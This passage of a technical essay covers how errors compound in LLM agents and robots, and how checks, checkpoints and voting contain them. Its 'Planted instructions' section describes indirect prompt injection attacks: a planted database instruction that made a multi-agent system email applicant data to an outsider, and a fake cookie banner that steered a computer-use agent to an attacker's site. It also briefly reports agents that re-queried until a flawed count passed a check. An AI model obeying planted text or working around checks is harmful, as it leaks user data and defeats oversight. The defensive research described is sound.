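| Grows by a fifth | Remove 0.7 units | 0.5 | 1.2 |

A system that recovers by itself has little to gain from feedback. Even a perfect correction would only reduce the error from 1.7 to 1, while a bad one can raise it to 58. But a system whose errors grow by themselves needs feedback.

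The recursion is only a rough guide because an agent's state is not a single number and its responses vary. But in every agent, the model takes its own earlier output as input at each step, which creates a feedback loop that is easy to overlook.

### Models that read their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop with a very simple task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn gives the model one word, and it has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and write the new total. The researchers supply the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to carry out the steps.

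The first tests used seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models could look up numbers or add pairs almost perfectly over long runs, so the difficulty came from doing both while keeping a total.

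Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward doesn't explain the fall. Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained earlier mistakes.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Larger models declined less, and the largest ones without reasoning, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. Greater size had largely eliminated the decline due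 to length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to produce a likely continuation will continue a pattern of mistakes as well as one of correct answers.

Suppose a model makes errors on 2 percent of turns when its history contains no errors, and each percentage point of errors in the history raises that rate by *b* percentage points. The error rate then settles at 2/(1 − *b*) percent, which is 4 percent for *b* = 0.5 and 20 percent for *b* = 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising until almost every answer is wrong. These values of *b* are only illustrations.

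Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the text. Another is that the context no longer contained their earlier reasoning, so they started each turn afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers, which fits both explanations. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

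Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80 percent accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could add no more than six.

The researchers then told the models to recheck their total at every turn, the most direct form of extra feedback. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step improved at first, but the checks filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. In this kind of recheck, the model doing the checking is also the source of any error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, likewise notes that self-correction without outside evidence doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

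Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it was given only its most recent turns. It could do without the earlier turns because the latest total contains everything needed from them. But an agent that issues refunds couldn't safely drop its record of which customers it has already paid.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 percent of those in GAIA, 33 percent in WebShop and 48 percent in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. But an agent can also repeat a mistake because it still misunderstands the task, whether or not the mistake is in its context.

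### What later experiments add

No one seems to have repeated the altered-history experiment on the newest models, but several studies from 2026 test parts of the explanation. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied how correct the earlier parts of a model's long answer were. Earlier errors made later ones more likely, and length had a separate effect at every level of correctness. *LEAD* (2026) found that giving each reasoning step its own isolated task helped more than only shortening the context.

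An error message can also make a small model repeat the error. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models saw a failed tool call and the message it returned, then repeated the call exactly in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the context. The models could sometimes use the message, but the text they had just written influenced them much more.

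Serval added text before every record in the ledger task described earlier. A list of the codes already seen roughly halved Qwen3-8B's error rate in recognising repeated codes, from 0.39 to 0.19 percent per step. But the list also caused counting errors in all 20 runs, while the model had made none without it. Irrelevant text disrupted the count in every run too. Relevant information can help with one part of a job while harming another, at least in a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

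Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on recent models in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks where an agent looks up values and enters them in a grid, such as a weekly plan. At 319 points where another model had entered a wrong value, they edited the history, left the grid unchanged, and let one of the two models continue. They then measured how many of the next two or three unfinished entries ended up correct.

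| Edit to the history | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| Added a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Added a true note naming the mistake and the right value | 66% |
| Left the mistaken step as it was | 50% |
| Rewrote the step as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

Both the true note and the rewritten step contained the right value, but only the note showed that the grid still needed correcting. The rewritten history made the grid look correct when it was still wrong.

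A second experiment varied both the message and whether the database change had taken effect. When the change had not taken effect, task success was 28 percent after a false success message and 45 percent after a true failure message. When it had, task success was 49 percent after a true success message and 38 percent after a false failure message.

These results qualify the case for removing mistakes from an agent's history. In the running-sum task, removing old mistakes from the context removes their influence. In a file system or database, the effects of a mistake remain after its record is deleted, and the agent needs to know about them. A short, accurate statement of what is still wrong seems better than a long record of failed attempts or a history that omits them.

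Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test self-conditioning directly, because the models in the grid experiment were continuing another model's work. The true note and the rewritten step also differed in position and apparent author. In addition, 71 percent of the grid runs reached the 24-step limit, so some might have recovered with more steps.

### Why robots run several actions without looking

In robotics, checking sensors less often can improve control. Many robots learn from recorded demonstrations by imitating them with a *policy*, a function that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. With *action chunking*, the policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives a new image. Chunking saves computation and can make movements smoother. Two theoretical papers from 2025 explain how it can also stop errors from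 growing.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learned policy can destabilise a system that is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. The proof uses two systems with different experts, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Each expert's corrections steady one system but destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well therefore makes errors in at least one system that grow exponentially with the number of steps.

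In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands or random ones produced larger errors at first. But those errors didn't build up, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned policy. Among the learned policies, those that ran four or eight actions at a time did better than the same kind of policy acting one step at a time.

The recursion shows how this can happen. Suppose errors in a system shrink by a fifth at each step, and a policy pushes 0.4 units the wrong way for each unit of error. The policy plans with a faulty model in which the error falls to 60 percent of its previous value at each step, despite the push. Starting from an error of 1, it plans pushes of 0.4, 0.24, 0.144 and so on.

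If the robot checks the error after every step, it replans before it reaches the smaller pushes later in the plan. The policy responds to an error of 1.2 with a larger push, and after eight steps the error is 4.3. If the robot carries out all eight actions without checking, the pushes fade and the system's own stability reduces the error to 0.47. Chunks of two or three actions would be too short, because the error would still be larger at the end of each chunk than at the start. With chunks of four or more actions, the error shrinks.

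Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a general version. They call a system stable if the gap between any two runs satisfies

gap at step t ≤ C × ρᵗ⁻¹ × starting gap + C × Σ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ʲ × (difference between the commands at step j)

where the sum covers all earlier steps, *C* is a constant and *ρ* is less than 1. The effects of a different start or a wrong command therefore fade over time. In the recursion, *ρ* corresponds to the size of *a₀*.

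If the real system has this property without feedback, and the policy would be stable on the model it plans with, then long enough chunks keep the real robot stable too, and the error no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task. The chunk length needed rises only with the logarithm of the system's constants, so fairly short chunks can be enough. This guarantee requires the robot to carry out the chunk, rather than predict ten actions and look again after the first.

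Acting without feedback does harm in an unstable system. If errors grow by a fifth at each step, a disturbance of one unit becomes 4.3 units after eight steps without feedback. Zhang and colleagues found chunking "disastrous" on a simulated running robot with unstable dynamics. To remedy this, they disturbed the expert during some demonstrations so that the policy could learn to recover.

Robot arms are often more stable because a faster controller beneath the policy measures the arm's position and steers it to each commanded point. While the robot carries out a chunk of actions, it doesn't detect changes in the scene, but it still measures the position of its own arm.

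It is less clear how often stability holds in practice. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to actions at many points in twelve simulated tasks. Errors clearly shrank in no more than 7 percent of the states in any test. When the robot carried on without looking, clear growth was much more common than clear shrinkage, though over 24 steps most states showed neither. Much of the growth came in the first few steps and then levelled off. Looking again after every step often stopped the clear growth but rarely made the error shrink. The theory therefore explains how chunking can help, but stability probably isn't the main reason chunking succeeds on all these tasks.

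The theory is also a poor argument for letting software agents act without checking the results. It concerns continuous movements. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that errors grow at most polynomially when actions are discrete, such as words or chess moves. And a database doesn't tend to return to the right state by itself.

### How long a robot can act blindly

A longer chunk leaves the robot slower to react when an object slips or someone moves it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, describe the compromise with a simple formula. Suppose each join between chunks costs *d*, because the new plan may not fit smoothly with the old one, and the loss within a chunk of *e* actions is *k* × *e* × ln(*e*). The total loss over *L* actions is then

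(L/e) × (d + k × e × ln e)

which is smallest at *e* = *d*/*k*. With *d* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.02, the best length is 10 actions. Rough joins favour longer chunks, and poor predictions favour shorter ones. Wang and colleagues use the formula only to show that a best length exists.

Their measurements fit this pattern, with success rising and then falling as the robot ran more actions between observations. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar curve, with success dropping below 80 percent on most groups of tasks once the robot ran more than 15 actions at a time. *GaussVLA* (2026) got better results with chunks of 20 actions than with chunks of 10, but worse results with 50. But observing after every action is sometimes best. In *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff* (2026), the baseline policy succeeded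 in 75.9 percent of trials with one action per observation, 71.0 percent with 25 and 53.9 percent with 50.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* that looking more often can make a robot perform worse even with moving objects, where frequent looks should help. In a conveyor-belt task, an early version of their policy worked best when it ran 5 actions between looks, but a later version worked best with 15. The later version had learned to start each chunk of actions with almost no movement. If the robot looked again too soon, it saw nearly the same scene and kept repeating the slow start.

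Shorter chunks also meant more waiting when the robot stood still while the policy computed the next chunk, and the object kept moving during each wait. With 10 actions per look, policies that made the robot wait succeeded in 20 percent of trials, while those that computed the next chunk during the movement succeeded in 60 to 75 percent. Each setting had only 15 to 20 trials, so small differences between methods mean little.

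### Planted instructions

Every check that brings outside text into an agent's context gives an attacker another opportunity to mislead it. A web page, email or database entry can contain instructions meant for the agent, such as an order to send private data to a stranger. This is called an *indirect prompt injection*. The model receives both the user's request and the planted instruction as text in its context, and it may follow the wrong one.

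CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks this route by fixing the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program that contains every tool call the agent may make. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. An ordinary program runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can refuse a call that breaks a security rule.

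Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be sent to a colleague. The planner writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them and sends the summary. If the notes contain an instruction to email a competitor, the summary may be wrong or misleading, but the program has no step that emails the competitor.

This protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A planted instruction in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data. But the third agent received the summary as part of its request, so its planner treated the planted text as an order and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and data between agents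 through separate channels.

On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 percent when it protected each agent individually, and in none with the separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks with the full protection, but only modestly fewer for the strongest models.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Not checking results is a much bigger disadvantage for agents that operate a graphical screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, while a tool for sending email takes the same inputs every time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write branches for the situations it can foresee.

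At each stage, the plan calls a separate vision model to describe the screen, then branches on the answer to a yes-or-no question about the description, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The planner never receives the description or the answer. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in an earlier benchmark with ordinary tools. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

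On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models that look at the screen before each action. Some smaller open models did up to 19 percent better with it, perhaps because a plan with explicit checks suits them better than improvising. Success rose considerably with several independent planning attempts, but this helps a user only if something can identify the attempt that worked.

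An agent with a fixed plan can also be attacked through its choice of branch, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie banner. The plan included a step for closing such banners, so the agent clicked on it and arrived at the attacker's site without departing from the plan. The researchers tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second vision model to confirm the result, but they also designed attacks that exploit weaknesses in both.

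*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) restricts which operations an agent may perform on approved websites. It doesn't settle how a planner that can't see the screen should recover from a state it didn't foresee. The paper's improved planning method prevented some failures on the first attempt but didn't eliminate the need for repeated attempts.

### Checks that leave the plan in control

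A fixed plan protects the agent because nothing it reads can add a new action. For the same reason, the agent can't invent a new response when something unexpected happens. It can still check its work, as long as the result of each check only selects among responses the planner has already written.

| Check | What decides the next step | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code counts the files in a folder | A number | Nothing, unless the attacker can also add or remove files |
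| Ordinary code compares a booking with the requested values | Match or mismatch | Cause a mismatch, if the attacker can edit the booking |
| An isolated model answers a yes-or-no question about a page | Yes or no | Cause a wrong answer and so a wrong branch |
| The planner reads the page and chooses what to do | Free text | Cause any action that the agent's permissions allow |

Many useful read-backs belong in the first two rows, including those that would have revealed the Gemini CLI agent's misplaced files and the hotel agent's unsaved request. These checks can catch silent failures without exposing the planner to outside text.

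Yes-or-no questions cover more situations, but the planner has to consider what happens if the answer is wrong. If a mismatch leads only to a second reading, a safe retry or a question to the user, an attacker who fakes a mismatch can waste time but do little else. If a "yes" releases a payment, a forged answer could be as harmful as a planted instruction.

Fides, another design from 2025, fixes less of the plan in advance. According to Foerster and colleagues, its planner chooses one action at a time but doesn't see the contents of the tools' results. Neither design works well when the agent is supposed to act on instructions in untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a shared document, the agent has to take instructions from the document, and anyone who can edit it can add an item.

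## Where to put checks and what they should measure

An agent that checks its work after every step spends much of its time checking, while one that checks only at the end may have to redo everything. Engineers who run long calculations on large computers have faced the same choice for decades, and their formulas are a useful starting point.

### How often to check

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the state to which work can return. Suppose a harness saves one every *W* steps, each save takes as long as *C* steps of work, and each step has a chance λ of going wrong. If every failure is loud, work stops at once and resumes from the latest snapshot. On average a failure comes halfway between two snapshots and wastes *W*/2 steps. The extra cost per step of useful work is then roughly

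C/W + λW/2

where C/W is the cost of saving and λW/2 the cost of repeated work. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

W = √(2C/λ)

This formula comes from Young's 1974 note, *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. Before then, people relied on rules of thumb. The IBM mainframe in Young's example ran for about 14.7 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save its state, so the formula gives an interval of 21 minutes between saves. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used Young's interval for fifty years.

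Young assumed that someone notices a failure as soon as it happens. A silent error gives no signal, so the harness needs a check to find it, at a cost of *V* steps. If the check comes just before each snapshot, the harness discovers the error only at the end of the interval and has to repeat all *W* steps instead of half of them. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, give the extra cost as roughly

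(V + C)/W + λW

which is smallest at

W = √((V + C)/λ)

A *checkpoint* is a point in a run where the harness checks the state and, if the state passes, saves a snapshot of it. In the table, each save or checkpoint counts as one step of work.

| Chance of an error per step | Loud errors: best interval | Extra cost | Silent errors: best interval | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 steps | 14% | 10 steps | 20% |
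| 0.1% | 45 steps | 4.5% | 32 steps | 6.3% |
| 0.01% | 141 steps | 1.4% | 100 steps | 2% |

If an agent has a 1 percent error rate per step, checks only at the end of a 100-step task, and starts again whenever the check fails, it carries out about 270 steps on average before it succeeds. With a checkpoint every ten steps, it needs the equivalent of about 120.

The exact interval between checks matters little. Doubling or halving the ten-step interval raises the extra work only from 20 to 25 percent. Because the interval depends on the square root of the error rate λ, a developer who misjudges λ by a factor of four sets an interval that is off by a factor of two, so the extra work is still no more than 25 percent. The failure rate also doesn't have to be constant. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula is a good first approximation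 for other patterns of failure.

Checks that take little work can also run more often than snapshots. If a check takes a tenth as much work as a step and a snapshot takes nine tenths, the best arrangement is three evenly spaced checks per snapshot. The harness then catches most errors before the end of the interval, and the overhead falls from 20 to 18 percent.

The formulas assume that a repeated step's chance of success is independent of earlier attempts, which is a less safe assumption for agents than for computer hardware. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in a supercomputer probably won't hit the same bit again, but an agent may well repeat its mistake after returning to the snapshot. Young noticed that computer failures also came in clusters, because people thought they had fixed the cause when they hadn't. The harness should give the agent the check's findings before it tries again.

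### When a check misses an error

If a check misses an error, the harness saves a corrupted state as a good one. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps, has a checkpoint every ten steps, and uses a check that catches 80 percent of errors. About 19 percent of its 100-step runs will then have an error in a snapshot. That is much better than the 63 percent of runs that would contain an error without checks, but the error is now in the copy the agent relies on for recovery. If a later check finds it, restoring the latest snapshot brings the error back, and the agent may repeat the same correct steps on the same wrong data until someone stops it.

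Keeping older snapshots only partly helps. Aupy and colleagues object that the snapshots take up storage, that all of them may be corrupt, and that nobody knows which is the last good one. Storage is a serious problem for a supercomputer with terabytes of memory to save, but rarely for an agent that edits a folder of documents. Finding the last good snapshot is equally hard for both.

Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, show how to keep an error-free snapshot of a calculation in which an error grows until a check is certain to detect it, at most *D* steps after it occurs. The program keeps two snapshots and runs a check every *D* − 1 steps. If the check passes, the program can delete the older snapshot, because any error in the newer one would have become visible by now. If the check fails, the program goes back to the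 older snapshot. Some agent errors also become visible over time, as when a wrong folder name eventually leads to a missing file. But a wrong amount in a ledger is no easier to notice after a thousand more entries, so there may be no value of *D* that works for such errors.

The general alternative is to run each stretch of work repeatedly until two results agree. This relies on two faulty runs never producing the same wrong result. That assumption is reasonable for random hardware faults, but two runs of the same language model may misread a sentence in the same way.

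*Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2015) compares checks by how long they take to run and by their *recall*, the share of errors they catch. A fast check with moderate recall can be worth having. The paper mentions a simple one for scientific data that catches about half of all errors with almost no false alarms. It also cites a proof that checks with false alarms are never worth including, but the proof assumes that a perfect check precedes every snapshot. Agents rarely have a perfect check, so a developer may have to accept some false alarms.

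### What each kind of check can miss

The checks available to an agent differ most in what they measure. The table ranks them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | What the agent believes it did | Anything the agent overlooked or misreported |
| A status code | Whether the command ran as written | A valid command with the wrong target, or a request that the tool partly ignored |
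| A read-back | Whether the changed item has the intended value | Damage elsewhere, missing items, and a wrong intention |
| An *invariant*, a property that must always hold, such as a total or a count | Whether the data as a whole fit together | Errors that leave the property unchanged |
| A test of the final outcome | Whether the finished work does what the user asked | Anything the test leaves out, and which step went wrong |

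Neither invariants nor read-backs are always the better check. Each catches mistakes the other misses, and using both takes little extra work. Suppose an agent copies 40 invoices into a ledger and swaps the amounts of two of them. The count and the total are still right, so those invariants miss the mistake, but a read-back of each entry against its invoice finds it. If the agent instead leaves out one invoice, every entry it made passes the read-back, and only the count and the total reveal the gap.

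A *hash* is a short code computed from a file's entire content, and it changes if even one character changes. Comparing hashes is a very good way to confirm that a file arrived intact after a move. It is much less useful after an edit, because the harness would need the exact text of the correct result in advance.

Testing the final outcome comes closest to measuring what the user cares about, but it happens too late to prevent a wrong payment halfway through the task. The agent must also work out where the fault began. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan, look for the earliest step that the evidence contradicts, and redo only the work from that step onward.

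The results depended heavily on the test. On a set of shopping tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 50.8 percent of the time in an ordinary agent loop and 55.8 percent with this method when it judged its own work. When the benchmark's scoring program listed the requirements the model's answer failed to meet, without explaining how to meet them, success rose to 98.3 percent. On travel planning, the corresponding figures were 86.0, 89.3 and 96.2 percent. Few users have a scoring program for their own tasks, so the researchers treat the highest figures as an upper bound. But many users could write down some exact requirements, such as a budget limit or a delivery date, for ordinary code to check.

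### What happens after a check fails

A correct check does little good if the agent can ignore it. In 2026, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* introduced SilentGuard, which tests each tool result against invariants and withholds any value that breaks one, so the model doesn't decide whether to heed the check.

The system targets services that ignore part of a request and return a normal-looking answer. The researchers found at least one such fault in 11 of 15 public research databases. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large.

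Suppose a catalogue holds 120 human samples, 30 of them from blood. An agent asks for the number of human blood samples, but the service ignores the tissue filter and returns 120, which looks as plausible as 30. SilentGuard sends two more queries, one for human samples that are not from blood and one for all human samples. The service returns 120 each time. The blood and non-blood counts should add up to the total of 120, but they add up to 240, so the service can't have applied the filters correctly.

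The researchers tested this on counting tasks with seven open models and faults that repeated on every call. They also tried a language model as judge, with and without the results of the extra queries.

| Response to a suspect count | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Judge without the extra queries, advising the agent | 71.7% |
| Judge without the extra queries, blocking suspect counts | 70.8% |
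| Judge with the extra queries, advising the agent | 71.2% |
| Judge with the extra queries, blocking suspect counts | 6.1% |
| Warning from the invariant check | 70.1% |
| Same warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% |

Blocking helped only when the judge had evidence from extra queries and could withhold the count from the agent. When the judge had that evidence but could only advise the agent that a count was suspect, the agent still reported the count in 77.4 percent of cases. When agents were allowed to give no number, the share of wrong answers still ranged from zero to 59 percent depending on the model. When the count was withheld, the share was 4 percent or less for every model. In a variant that rejected the bad count but left it visible, some agents kept sending new queries until one passed the check.

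SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by getting the agent to give no answer. With a fault present, correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent because the agent usually reported that it couldn't determine the count. Accuracy on tasks without faults stayed at 84.9 percent. For three versions of GPT-5.6, wrong answers fell from 70.2 to 0.5 percent.

Checking an invariant can't detect errors that preserve it. On six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after finishing the system, wrong answers fell only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent, and correct answers also fell, from 38.9 to 19.0 percent. A version that tried to automatically repair bad counts found more correct ones, but it also marked 49 wrong counts as verified, which a user would have trusted more than unchecked numbers.

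For real databases, a much simpler check worked about as well as SilentGuard. When agents used documentation with one wrong filter name, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.3 percent. Rejecting any request that used a parameter not on the database's published list alone reduced them to 21.0 percent.

### Before an action that can't be undone

The interval formulas treat every error as equally costly, since each one only means repeating some work. Real errors differ far more. Suppose an action has a chance *q* of being wrong and a wrong one causes a loss *L*. A check that catches a share *r* of errors and costs *V* is worth making if

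q × r × L > V

If 1 percent of actions are wrong and a ten-cent check catches 80 percent of them, the check pays for itself whenever a mistake would cost more than $12.50. That rules out checking every web search but justifies a check before almost any payment or deletion.

The check has to come before an action such as sending an email or making a payment, because restoring a snapshot changes only the state that the harness saved. It doesn't unsend the email or return the money. If the snapshot dates from before the payment, the restored agent has no record of paying and may pay again. The harness therefore needs a log of outside actions that it doesn't roll back. Restored agents can also be open to attack, which *ACRFence* (2026) aims to prevent.

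Microsoft's Durable Task extension for agents saves each completed agent call and doesn't run it again after a crash. This prevents most accidental repeats, but a payment could still be repeated if the system crashes after it goes through and before the extension saves the result. The extension can also pause a workflow for hours or weeks until a person approves the next step. In one of Microsoft's examples, an expense claim needs a manager's approval and then separate budget and compliance approvals before the agent pays it.

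An automatic check can compare a command with fixed limits before the command runs. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for laboratory robots, where a wrong command can ruin a sample or damage a machine. Ordinary code compares every command with the limits of 22 instruments, such as the top speed of a centrifuge, and blocks any command that exceeds them. In simulation, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model, the system scored 95.6 percent for compliance with the limits, compared with 21.0 percent for a standard agent loop with the same tools.

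Compliance is a weak measure of correctness, though. When the same model wrote the commands without tools or an agent loop, it scored 99.6 percent for compliance but only 28.7 percent for choosing the right parameter values. BioProAgent scored 61.0 percent on parameter values. A limit check stops a centrifuge from running too fast, but it can't detect a permitted speed that is wrong for the sample.

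### Commands that are safe to repeat

After a timeout, an agent can't tell whether its action took effect, so retrying without checking first is risky. In one of the SilentGuard tests, a harness that sent every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

An agent can check an action by reading back the result, but that result can be out of date. The simulated tools in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) include one that publishes posts on social networks. A new post on Weibo can take up to three minutes to appear in the tool's list of posts. If the connection drops while the agent is posting and it checks the list immediately, it may miss a post that went through and publish it again. The tool can't list posts on X at all. Under the study's rules, agents should wait out any documented delay before concluding that a post doesn't exist. An agent that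 can't confirm what happened should ask a person or report the result as uncertain.

Some services accept a label called an *idempotency key* with each request so that they can detect repeats. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes requiring a key on every call to a tool that changes data. The system computes the key from chosen fields of the request. If the same key arrives again within 24 hours, the system returns the saved result of the first call instead of creating a second support ticket. If the key includes the ticket's title, an agent that writes "Printer broken" on the first attempt and "Broken printer" on the second still creates two tickets. If the key uses too few fields, the service may treat a second real order as a repeat and drop it.

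Another solution is to use a command that gives the same result however often it runs. For example, if a shop has 100 items in stock and receives 50 more, an agent can set the stock record to 150 instead of adding 50 to it.

| Record before the command | Command | After one run | After two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | Add 50 | 150 | 200 |
| 100 (correct) | Set to 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 90 (an earlier error) | Add 50 | 140 | 190 |
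| 90 (an earlier error) | Set to 150 | 150 | 150 |

Running the "add" command twice makes the record wrong, but running "set" twice is harmless. The "set" command also removes the earlier error of ten items, even though the agent never measured it, because setting has a multiplier of 0 in the previous section's error recursion. Adding has a multiplier of 1, so an old error persists.

Homing a motor against a hard stop works the same way, because the carriage ends up at the stop wherever it started. Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, extended the idea to objects in an unknown orientation. They attached a tray to an industrial robot arm and wrote a planning program that calculated a series of tilts from a simple model of sliding. When the tray tilts, a part slides into a wall and turns until it rests there, so several starting orientations lead to the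 same final one. Each further tilt can reduce the number of possible orientations until only one remains, without the use of a camera or touch sensor. The textbook section *Nonprehensile Manipulation* gives the example of an L-shaped Allen wrench, which a few tilts can bring into a known orientation.

Erdmann and Mason acknowledged that a suitable series of tilts exists only for some objects and that their programs worked "sometimes". The method needs a good model of how each action narrows the possibilities, and *Interactive Perception* (2016) warns that complex systems may not have one. *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences* (2018) explores random sequences of actions, which would avoid planning separate movements for each part.

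A command that sets a value works only if the agent knows the correct final value, which can change while the agent is working. If the shop sells 20 items after the agent reads the stock but before it writes 150, the "set" command erases the sale from the count, whereas adding 50 would have preserved it. A service can prevent this by accepting the new value only if the record still holds the value the agent read. A "set" command can also fail without reporting an error, so the agent still needs to read the value back after an important change.

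### Steps that others depend on, and handovers

A check is also more useful when many later steps depend on the result. If an agent converts 400 expenses with one exchange rate, a single lookup to check that rate protects all 400 entries, whereas checking the last entry protects only that entry. Similarly, every later move the Gemini CLI agent made used the folder that its first command was supposed to create.

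Another good place for a check is just before a handover between agents or sessions, when the check can still compare the file with the original. The agent that receives the file may have no access to the original, as in the DELEGATE-52 tests.

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Shen, Gong and colleagues trained a model to find the best moments to intervene. Their steering agent watches another agent search for information and can send it advice. After each step, it quickly predicts, yes or no, whether advice would change the outcome. If the predicted effect is large enough, it reasons at length and writes the advice. To train it, the researchers restarted searches from the same intermediate point with and without advice and compared the final results.

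On seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained steering agent raised the average score from 42.7 to 49.4, with 0.93 interventions per task. Without training, it raised the score by only 1.8 points with a similar number of interventions, and an untrained model that reviewed the work at the end lowered the score by about one point. When the trained agent intervened most often, it raised the score by 17.1 points. More supervision therefore helped, but each intervention helped most when the agent chose only a few moments to intervene.

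The effect of training was even clearer in a team of five agents with different roles, where the steering agent could intervene only at handovers. When the untrained version intervened at every handover, the score fell by 7.1 points and turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. The trained version raised the score by 5.3 points with only a small increase in turns.

The searching agents in these experiments used small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the main one was weaker than the model that supervised it. Some of the gain may come from the supervisor's greater ability rather than from good timing. Trained steering also improved results on two of three harder benchmarks with live web search, while average accuracy on the third stayed at 49.5 percent. All these tasks involved looking things up, so they don't show whether supervision would prevent a wrong payment or deletion.

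### Voting on every step

At the other extreme, a system can check every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that did this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

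MAKER gives every move to a new model call. The call receives a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks, and returns the next move and the new positions. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has received *k* more votes than any other. If each call is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the wrong calls all give the same wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

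1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

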